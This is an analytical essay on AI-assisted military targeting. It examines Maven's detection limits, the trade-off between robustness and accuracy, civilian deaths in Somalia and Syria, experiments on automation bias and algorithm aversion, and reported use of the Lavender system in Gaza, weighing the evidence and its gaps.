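Camouflage is harder to handle than snow because an enemy can change it in response to the software. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets on his front, "because they are all still camouflaged". He thinks automatic targeting works well in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open. His company leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

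### Whether robustness costs accuracy

An enemy can also attack the model itself. Researchers have known for more than a decade that tiny changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make a neural network label it wrongly. Training a network on such altered images makes it better at resisting them but often less accurate on ordinary images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that in some cases this loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

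Their proof uses an artificial problem with two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. One strong feature equals *y* with probability *p*, say 95%. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each with an average of 0.03*y* and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its average of 0.03*y* is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time.

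Now let an opponent shift every weak feature by 0.06 in the wrong direction. The mean moves to −0.03*y*, and the same classifier is right only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is unaffected by such a small shift, but it is never more than 95% accurate. In general, any classifier whose ordinary error rate is at most δ has an accuracy under this attack of at most

*p*δ / (1 − *p*).

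With *p* = 0.95 and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 19%. Tsipras and colleagues also found that networks trained to resist such attacks relied on features that made more sense to people, so a gain in interpretability may partly offset the accuracy lost to robustness.

The theorem depends on an opponent who can change every feature slightly, always in the most harmful direction. Weather doesn't do this, and a crew with a camouflage net cannot do it precisely, so the theorem does not show that a detector must get worse in sunshine to get better in snow. Adding snowy images to the training data is a different remedy, and a network with enough capacity may learn both conditions.

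Larger models have also lost less accuracy on ordinary images when trained to resist deliberately altered ones. In *Double Visual Defense*, Zeyu Wang and colleagues (2025) used a very large collection of altered web images to train image-text models from scratch. These models resisted attacks much better than earlier models hardened against them, and also recognised ordinary images better. This suggests that part of the earlier loss came from too little data or from hardening a model only after its main training. Web photographs differ greatly from drone video, so the result is only indirect evidence about Maven.

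### The strike at Barisha

A correct detection can also lead to civilian deaths. On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a Syrian called Barakat home after his day's work at an olive press.

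*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven then detected a vehicle the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review, which it opened after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR.

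If this account is right, the detector correctly identified a vehicle, and an accuracy test would count the detection as a success. But a box around a vehicle does not show who is inside or where they are going, and the commander had little time to find out in the middle of a raid. Better image recognition would not have prevented the strike unless it had also helped someone recognise the passengers as farm workers.

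Maven may have made the strike possible, since no person had noticed the vehicle. But the observers might have seen it moments later, and the public account does not include what the commander knew or why he judged the vehicle a threat.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Shabibi's article, which the Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars published together in November 2026, also compares American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's arrival. Airwars collects local reports of each alleged strike and records a minimum and maximum number of civilian deaths. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results for the two years on either side of December 2017:

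| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, and an increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. If the number of deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians.

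The change in the share of harmful strikes is less certain. One in seven is about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes, and one in five is about 31 of the 153 later ones. If we treat the strikes as independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17. The risk per strike may have risen, but chance could also produce a difference of this size.

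American rules for strikes changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be unharmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The Intercept article acknowledges these changes and the greater use of private contractors.

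The timing suggests that the rule change mattered more than Maven, at least at first. SpaceWar, citing Amnesty International, reports 34 strikes in 2017 after Trump's declaration and 47 in 2018. That is about 3.8 a month in the nine months after the rules changed and 3.9 a month in the year after Maven arrived. The pace jumped to 12 a month in early 2019, when Maven may have been contributing more. But Maven can hardly explain an increase that began eight months before it reached the country, and the first troops to receive the software had disconnected it.

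Changes in how deaths were recorded could also affect the comparison. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. If Airwars searched local sources more thoroughly than the Bureau did, later deaths would be more likely to be recorded. The same page lists at least 91 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only incidents with stronger evidence. The analysis of Maven gives at least 104 for just four years, so it must include weaker reports or figures that Airwars has since revised.

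Choosing different dates reverses the result for deaths per strike. According to Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths*, Airwars counted 67 American actions and at least 59 civilian deaths under Trump's two predecessors, and 276 actions and at least 134 civilian deaths during his four years. The minimum number of civilian deaths per action fell from 0.88 to 0.49. These figures do not show that Maven saved lives either, because they include ground raids and the earlier period covers many years.

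The military disputed that so many civilians had died. According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command said that hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. The command had denied even these until an internal review, and then told PRI (2019) that it was committed to transparency. Its count is hard to accept because Amnesty documented 14 civilian casualties in five strikes, and The Intercept (2019) cites experts who thought that looser targeting standards might have led the military to count dead civilians as combatants.

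Shabibi's narrower claim, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia, is fair. Testing the stronger suggestion, that it increased harm, would require records the Pentagon has not released, especially those showing which strikes used the software. Researchers could then compare strikes that used Maven with others made under the same rules, in the same region and against similar targets.

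### The case for Maven

Supporters argue that software can prevent deaths by spotting people quickly. In one incident, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot the shepherd, whereas Maven took less than a second when the project's team later ran the same video through it. This is a real benefit, but the evidence for it is one video that the team itself chose to test.

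Other examples are more speculative. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of the Maven team wrote that the civilians would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. Another told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot" in a friendly-fire incident he had witnessed in 2011. Neither man could know this, and automation does not rule out such mistakes. In 2003, the Patriot batteries' software misidentified friendly aircraft.

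The evidence that Maven saves labour is stronger. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, about 20 soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the platform in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On its busiest day in 2022, the corps passed 267 potential targets to Ukraine. Palantir told the Intercept and Airwars that its technology was critical to deterring war and protecting civilians.

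Automation that saves labour can increase civilian harm if commanders use it to strike more often. An official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000. If commanders used all of that capacity, civilian harm per strike would have to fall by about 90% to keep the total from rising. In Somalia, where strikes rose by a factor of 2.4, it would have had to fall by 58%. More strikes can also save lives, for example by destroying missile launchers before they fire, so the total harm depends on how commanders use the extra capacity.

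It also depends on how carefully people check the boxes. A glance is enough to reject a cloud labelled as a school bus, but deciding whether a pickup truck carries fighters or farm workers takes longer. One officer told Manson that he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession.

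## Experiments on people who decide with a machine's advice

An officer who keeps accepting the software's recommendations may be trusting it too much, or the software may be right. Researchers can tell which by testing people on cases with known answers and counting two kinds of error. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, which is a form of automation bias when the advice comes from a machine. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion when the adviser is a machine.

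Overruling a machine can be as dangerous as obeying it. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from American carriers. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the right angle and a manual correction makes a crash more likely.

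A remedy for over-reliance can make under-reliance worse, so a study has to measure both. Suppose an instructor warns some operators that their software makes mistakes. Researchers then give warned and unwarned operators 200 yes-or-no cases in which the operator's first answer and the software's advice disagree. These counts are invented:

| Error | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts wrong advice (100 cases) | 40 | 20 |
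| Rejects right advice (100 cases) | 20 | 50 |
| All errors | 60 | 70 |

Someone who counted only the first row would report that the warning had halved the errors, although it increased the total.

Whether the warning reduces errors also depends on how accurate the software is. In this experiment, the software is wrong in half of the disagreements. If software in actual use were right in 180 of 200 disagreements, the same warning would raise the number of errors from 44 to 94. If it were right in only 40, the warning would cut errors from 72 to 52.

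### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

Most earlier experiments on automation bias used small American samples, and few used military tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan.

Participants in the survey had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times with feedback. In the next ten rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and could not see every feature clearly. After most answers, a "team member" offered an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers described this adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in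 testing. They randomized the advice so that it was right about half the time, regardless of how they had described the adviser.

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall with experience. People who know nothing about AI would distrust it, people who know a little would overrate their understanding, and people who know a lot would recognise its limits. The researchers measured experience with an index that combined a short quiz, familiarity with the subject and use of AI products. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% and fell to 16% at the top.

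They interpret the peak as automation bias, but changing an answer is not necessarily an error. When there are two possible answers and the advice is randomly right half the time, it will contradict the first answer in half of all rounds, regardless of the participant's skill. If few participants changed an answer the advice supported, a 25% rate of changed answers means they followed the advice in about half of the disagreements. Whether that is too often depends on the adviser's accuracy, which participants were never told.

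The answers that people changed are better evidence. Some changes corrected a mistake and others introduced one. Among participants who did badly when practising, about half of the changes were corrections for those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. Experience of AI may therefore help people judge when to follow the machine's advice, which is more useful than following it more or less often.

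People changed their answers most often when the adviser was described as a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was described as still in testing, they followed an AI more often than a human.

Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. The practice scores cast doubt on this, because participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 right, when tossing a coin would have given 2.5. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to take advice, whereas a trained operator often recognises the aircraft. Even within the survey, participants with perfect practice scores changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

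Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions entirely correctly, so the upper end of the curve depends on few real experts. The survey also dates from 2022, when people's experience of AI was usually with translation software or film recommendations. Participants faced no consequences for a wrong answer, while a Patriot operator's mistake could kill a pilot or let a missile through.

### West Point cadets and Israeli personnel

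Three years later, in *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They counted errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

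| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice when the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. The adjusted estimate accounts for differences in practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. The 95% confidence intervals for the two groups do not overlap.

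Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and lessons about AI helped the cadets, who scored well above the public on AI background. Their statistical model gives this explanation little support. Neither AI background nor practice scores significantly predicted who followed wrong advice, yet the difference between cadets and the public remained. The nonsignificant result for AI background also fits poorly with the earlier finding that reliance rises and falls with AI experience, though this sample was much smaller and the outcome was different.

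Something other than the AI lessons may explain the difference. The cadets all attended one selective American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets also took the test three years later than the public sample, and earned a small bonus towards their course grade for taking part. The study had no group of cadets without AI lessons, so it cannot show what effect the lessons had. The researchers do not settle on a cause.

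The figures for algorithm aversion are much less reliable. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant changed an answer, so a cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly before the AI agreed was counted as rejecting correct advice. In the public sample, this method gives 718 rejections in roughly 800 rounds with correct advice, or about nine in ten. Many of these rejections, probably most, came from participants who had already answered correctly.

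Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. But the flaw also undermines their conclusions that aversion was more common than automation bias and that the cadets were just as prone to it as the public. To test either conclusion, they would have to count only the rounds in which the person and the AI disagreed, as in the invented example of the warning.

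The Israeli experiments in *Black Box Warfare* suggest more caution about AI. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. The West Point cadets, by contrast, changed their answers about equally often for human and AI advisers. The results may differ because approving a strike that could kill civilians is a more serious decision than naming an aircraft in a survey.

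The Israeli result shows that participants trusted AI less than people, but not that they trusted it less than its accuracy warranted. If, for example, officers were right about 90% of targets and the software about 70%, preferring the officers would have been sensible. People who know that researchers are watching may also deliberate more than they would on a busy shift. Shereshevsky describes the work as a single study with clear limitations and asks for more research on the conditions that push people towards bias or aversion.

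Some people may not weigh the advice at all. In 2024, researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra put participants through simulated battlefield scenes and recorded whether they chose to shoot. Their paper *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* concerns software that labels objects on a screen, and notes that there is little evidence for the common assumption that such labels reduce errors. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* reports that people using such a tool may not always take its data into account. A low rate of over-reliance is therefore not proof of good judgement, because someone who ignores every label will never follow a wrong one.

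### Joint Activity Testing

The advice in the aircraft experiments was either right or wrong. A real system may give confident, correct advice in one case, vague advice in the next and badly misleading advice in a third. Users' average performance can hide how they handle each kind of advice.

Engineers at Ohio State University began developing a method for this problem in 2020. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe it as measuring how people and machine perform together as the challenge increases. Testers choose cases with known outcomes, including some that the AI handles well, some moderately and some badly. People judge the cases with and without its help. The testers compare the results at each level of AI performance to see whether the team gets worse gradually or suddenly. The pattern also gives them some basis for predicting how the team would handle cases outside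 the test.

Their largest published trial involved 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses, according to Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed ten intensive-care cases from hospital records and rated their concern for the patient on a scale up to 10. They saw only the patient's data in some cases, while in others they also saw the AI's estimate of the risk of an emergency, notes highlighting relevant data, or both.

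The researchers explain the results in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding the highlighted notes to a prediction made no significant difference.

A decline of more than 100% is possible because the score measures how well participants separated emergencies from other cases. Suppose that without AI they gave emergencies an average concern rating of 7 and other patients 3, a gap of 4 points. An improvement of 60% widens the gap to 6.4 points. A decline of 100% closes it, so participants are equally concerned about both groups. A decline of 120% reverses it, so they are more concerned about the stable patients than the emergencies.

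The algorithm did poorly on some cases that participants found easy on their own. Participants could have relied on their own judgement for those cases and on the algorithm for others, but they followed its misleading predictions even where their own judgement was better. Follow-up analysis suggested that they were still thinking about the patients and had not simply deferred to the algorithm, but they could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones.

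An average would have hidden this. Suppose the AI improves performance by 60% when it helps and worsens it by 108% when it misleads, the midpoints of the two ranges, and that it misleads people in one case in twenty. The average is still a gain of about 52%. It would become a loss only if the AI misled people in more than a third of cases.

Joint Activity Testing takes time and money, and its developers admit that it needs considerable expertise. They also have an interest in promoting it, and most of their earlier studies had only 20 to 30 participants. Still, it fills a gap. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that testers have concentrated on the technical product and neglected how it fits with its operators. In *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), HFES, the main American society for research on people and machines, asks Congress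 to ban AI from defence and other critical uses unless tests show, among other things, that it helps people detect and respond to its errors.

### From the ward to the operations room

In both remote patient monitoring and military surveillance, one person watches many streams of data in which real emergencies are rare, and software flags where to look. In aviation, Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes flight crews with automated cues who followed wrong cues more often than crews with paper checklists made wrong decisions, and who talked to one another less before acting. If soldiers did the same, their teams would lose some of the cross-checking that high-reliability researchers credit with preventing accidents.

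The size of the nursing effect is harder to transfer. Most participants were students, and experienced analysts might resist a bad prediction better, though the Ohio State researchers say that years of experience do not reliably predict who recovers from an AI's mistakes. The 100% collapse in the nursing study and the 8% of West Point cadets' rounds in which wrong advice prevailed measure different things. The cadets also answered before they saw any advice and had a guide to check it against, whereas the nurses saw the prediction together with the patient's data. That difference in procedure could matter more than the difference between a hospital and an army.

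The problem could be worse in security work, for two reasons. First, an analyst may never learn whether a building was a weapons store, whereas a nurse usually learns within hours whether a patient has deteriorated, and so can gradually find out when the software is unreliable. Second, the nurses' patients were not trying to fool the software, but an enemy can look for the kinds of case that mislead it and create more of them, for example with decoys. Even if one case in twenty is misleading in peacetime, the share might rise in a war.

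Morey and Rayo write that their laboratory has begun to use Joint Activity Testing in intelligence analysis as well as healthcare. Trials with working analysts could answer much of this question, particularly if some cases included deliberate deception.

### Remedies

Armed forces support training most strongly, but the evidence for it is indirect. The West Point comparison is consistent with a benefit from training but doesn't isolate its effect. The nursing researchers told Ohio State News that good software and a brief introduction to it are not enough to make a system safe. Hawley's years with Patriot crews led him to doubt that even long training would make people reliable supervisors. An academy could test training directly, at low cost by military standards, by randomly assigning cadets to take an AI course this term or next and counting both kinds of error in each group before the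 second group starts.

Another idea is to let people see the AI fail. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Occasional failures may therefore keep users alert. But Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people who had seen a system fail distrusted it even when it was normally very reliable, as in the invented warning example. Trainers might limit this distrust by showing both where the system fails, such as in snow, and where it works well. The West Point and Israeli experiments did not test this approach.

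Asking people to decide before they see the advice should make it harder for them to adopt the machine's answer without thinking. Both aircraft experiments did this with every participant, so neither can show how much it helped. The closest support comes from a 2025 review, also cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a recommendation and verify it independently. The procedure also creates a record of the operator's own judgement, which a commander could use to count both kinds of error. However, it takes time, and people who have committed to an answer may stubbornly defend it. A first answer also adds little if the operator has only the information the software provides.

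Changes to the interface have more experimental support. In *The Devil You Don't Know*, a study for the US intelligence community's university, Hood (2023) found that people who did not consider themselves experts accepted an AI's advice significantly more often when its format changed each time. A later survey suggested that they did so consciously. Hood therefore recommends a standard interface. When experienced professionals could choose how much explanation they received, they disliked the AI less and were more accurate, whichever level they chose. An agency could apply both findings by letting analysts choose a format once and then keeping it the same.

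Hood's participants also reported relying more on advice that came with more explanation, but their decisions showed no such increase. People can misjudge how much AI helps them, too. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study by the research organisation METR in which software developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time but believed they had been 20% faster. An armed force that evaluates interfaces by asking users whether they help could easily choose the wrong one.

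Two interface changes have been tested on military personnel. The extra detail in the Israeli experiments made participants more willing to act on the software's information, but that does not mean they made better choices. At West Point, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. The researchers had set both advisers to be right only half the time, so the label the cadets trusted had no bearing on accuracy. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust.

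## Israel's Lavender system and the time given to human review

West Point cadets followed advice more readily when researchers told them the adviser had been extensively tested. Israeli intelligence officers describe something similar in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. They say that after a sample check found a targeting system called Lavender to be right about 90% of the time, the army let them approve the people it marked with hardly any further checking. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each person. The Israeli military denies that it uses AI to identify militants.

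The main account is *Lavender* (2024), which the journalist Yuval Abraham wrote for the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. His sources were six unnamed intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war.

### How a person received a score

According to the officers, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that developed Lavender, describes a similar machine without naming it. Features that could raise a person's rating included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

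In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning. Most classifiers learn from examples of both classes, but here the army had only a list of known members. Everyone else was unlabelled, a mixture of civilians and members it had not yet found. If the known members are a random selection of all members, then for a person with features *x*,

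P(known | *x*) = *c* × P(member | *x*),

where *c* is the share of members already known. A model that predicts who is on the list will then also rank people correctly by their chance of being a member, although it has never seen a confirmed civilian.

The known members were probably not a random sample. A senior officer, B., told Abraham that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and that the army wanted to use Lavender to find them. If the list consisted mainly of commanders, a high score means that someone resembles the people the army had already noticed. Another source said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A model trained on their phone records would be more likely to mark other civilians.

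Because the data had no confirmed civilians, the army could learn how often Lavender was wrong only by checking some of its results by hand. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred marked people and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. From then on, the sources say, officers had to treat a marking almost as an order and did not need to look at the intelligence behind it. Other software, including "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when a marked man entered his family's home, which the air force could then bomb.

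### Gospel, and the military's reply

Lavender marked people, whereas an earlier system, Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), proposed buildings. +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory* reports that Gospel also recommended the homes of suspected members, so the two overlapped in practice. There is much more official information about Gospel. In November 2023 the military said through its spokesperson that it used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that an AI-based targeting centre had produced 100 new targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas the army had once produced about 50 a year in Gaza. The military announced that it had struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the new war, or about 430 a day, compared with at most 122 a day in the 2014 war.

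The Israeli military, however, calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of people whom forces may attack, in a statement published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024). The military also says that analysts must examine each target independently and that it has no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. Wood and colleagues note that Israel has likened Lavender to a glorified Excel sheet. Even if that comparison is fair, a spreadsheet that ranked people by a score would also need a threshold and a review.

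A 2023 lecture makes the denial of any predictive system hard to accept. The head of Unit 8200's AI centre, introduced as "Col. Yoav", told an audience at Tel Aviv University about a machine that finds dangerous people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, though he stressed that people make the decisions. Abraham obtained footage and slides from the lecture, but they do not show how officers used the machine after October 2023.

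The claim about independent examination is harder to judge because the military's statement describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did, so both could be accurate. The table lists the evidence for each main claim.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The military used AI to produce targets faster | Its own statements about Gospel |
| Unit 8200 had software that ranked people and applied a threshold | An officer's filmed lecture |
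| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four unnamed officers; the military denies that a kill list existed |
| A sample check found 90% accuracy | Unnamed officers |
| Review took about 20 seconds | B., describing his own work; other sources also say that officers checked only the target's sex |
| Officers lowered the threshold when targets ran short | B. |

The count of four officers comes from *The machine did it coldly* (McKernan and Davies, 2024), the Guardian's report on the same testimony. Abraham had shared the testimony with the newspaper, so its report is not independent confirmation. Two of the claims that matter most for human review, the 20 seconds and the lower threshold, depend largely on one man. B. had direct knowledge and admitted to conduct that reflects badly on him, which makes him more believable, but he could not have seen how every targeting room worked. *The Israel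 Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully test the reports without access to the systems.

### What 20 seconds allows

If 10% of the 37,000 were marked wrongly, 3,700 people were misidentified. Nobody has published how many of those marked were attacked, so this is not a count of deaths. The 10% is also uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone would allow a true error rate between about 7% and 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The base-rate problem behind Patriot's false alarms applies here too, because 3,700 people are only 0.16% of Gaza's population, and even an error rate that low produces thousands of mistakes when a system screens a whole population.

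At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 people takes about 206 hours. The next table shows how long 100 analysts working ten hours a day would need if each review took longer. Only the first row comes from the testimony, and the others are rough guesses at what a reviewer could do in the time.

| Time per person | Total hours | Time for 100 analysts | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 2 hours | Whether the voice on the phone is male |
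| 5 minutes | 3,083 | 3 days | Whether the phone still belongs to the person named |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 19 days | Why the score is high, and whether a civilian job explains it |
| 4 hours | 148,000 | 148 days | Independent evidence of membership, rank and address |

The officers listened for a male voice because the armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice meant Lavender had made a mistake. But B. said that most of its mistakes occurred when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man, which the check could not catch. Police officers, civil defence workers and men who shared a militant's name and nickname would also pass it. B. said that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

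A more interpretable model would have made little difference under this procedure. An explanation such as "same WhatsApp group as a known militant, three phones in a year" helps only if the reviewer has time to find out why the person was in the group or had three phones. It is unclear from public accounts whether Lavender could produce reasons for a score, but officers reportedly had no duty to look for any.

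One of Abraham's sources defended the short review. Before the war, officers had built a detailed case against each person they planned to kill, but the list then had only a few dozen senior men. Once the army had decided to attack tens of thousands of junior members, he said, it could not spend that much time on each and had to accept mistakes. The table's estimate for four-hour reviews supports his argument, since they would have taken 100 analysts about five months.

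It does not support him on the half-hour review. The army's targeting division had hundreds of staff, and 100 of them could have reviewed the whole list in under three weeks. A Patriot crew had about a minute because a missile might be about to hit it, whereas a junior militant asleep at home was rarely so urgent a threat. Analysts could have done the slow checks in advance and confirmed only the phone and the people in the house just before a strike. If a half-hour review had caught half of the 3,700 errors, it would have cleared 1,850 people and taken ten working hours for each person cleared. Reviewers would also have rejected some real members, a loss the army would have had to weigh.

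### Who sets the threshold

The figure of 37,000 was a peak. The number kept changing, B. said, depending on "where you set the bar" for counting someone as a member of Hamas. A threshold on a person's score works like the one on Maven's boxes, with the difference that everyone above it became a possible target for bombing. These figures are invented:

| Threshold | People marked | Marked wrongly | Error rate, whole list | Error rate, newly added people |
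|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 8,000 | 320 | 4% | |
| 80 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 14% |
| 70 | 37,000 | 8,800 | 24% | 40% |

Suppose staff check a sample at a threshold of 80 and find that 90% of the people on the list are members. Later an officer needs more targets and lowers the threshold to 70. Everyone still thinks the system is 90% accurate, but four in ten of the people added are not members. The sample included nobody with a score between 70 and 80, so it gave no information about them.

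Lavender's list seems likely to have been less accurate at its peak of 37,000 names than when staff took the sample that put its accuracy at 90%. At that accuracy, the full list would have contained 33,300 genuine militants, but Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, according to +972 Magazine. Members of Islamic Jihad could make up some of the difference, but Lavender would still have had to find most of the members of both groups, including junior ones whom Israel had never tracked. B. said that when the army defined "operative" more broadly, the machine began to mark police officers and civil defence staff.

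In the invented table, lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 means wrongly marking 6,800 people to find another 10,200 members. A minister or military lawyer given that choice in those words would recognise it as a decision about how many civilians to endanger, but an officer can make it by changing one number. One source said that fairly junior people made such decisions. He said he added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking software on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had slowed, and only later thought of it as "a serious decision".

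The demand for targets came from the top. About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) takes this exchange from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. Netanyahu's question concerned bombing in general and does not show that anyone ordered a lower threshold for Lavender. But B. describes the same pressure in the targeting rooms, with superiors shouting for more targets. He said that when nobody on the list scored high enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold", so the standard of evidence for killing someone depended on how many targets the army had left.

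Two of the officers described a second number that worked in a similar way: for each junior militant, the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. B. recalled that the limit later fell to five, which made attacks difficult because a whole family at home could exceed it, and then rose again. A fixed limit saves time because nobody has to weigh each strike separately. The military says it weighs each strike individually and does not set such limits by category. For comparison, an American general who helped run the air war against Islamic State said he needed special permission from the head of Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

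### New testimony in 2026

In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. In an article of the same name, Abraham and Szor (2026) write that they had already published some of this testimony in their earlier reports. The 24 may therefore include some of the original six, so their testimony is not a separate check on the Lavender story.

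The IDF, Israel's military, first replied that nobody could verify who the witnesses were, or even whether they had served. In a longer rebuttal three weeks later, it described them as junior intelligence personnel whose accounts nobody had corroborated, according to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026). This description seems to accept that they served in intelligence. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*, reports that the military again denied letting AI select targets.

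The Guardian, which co-produced the film, said it was false to describe the witnesses as junior officers. It said the investigation also drew on classified documents and more than 100 sources, according to Maariv's *אחרי תגובת צה"ל* ("After the IDF's response"). Those documents could strengthen the case considerably if they recorded Lavender's thresholds or the rules for reviewing its results.

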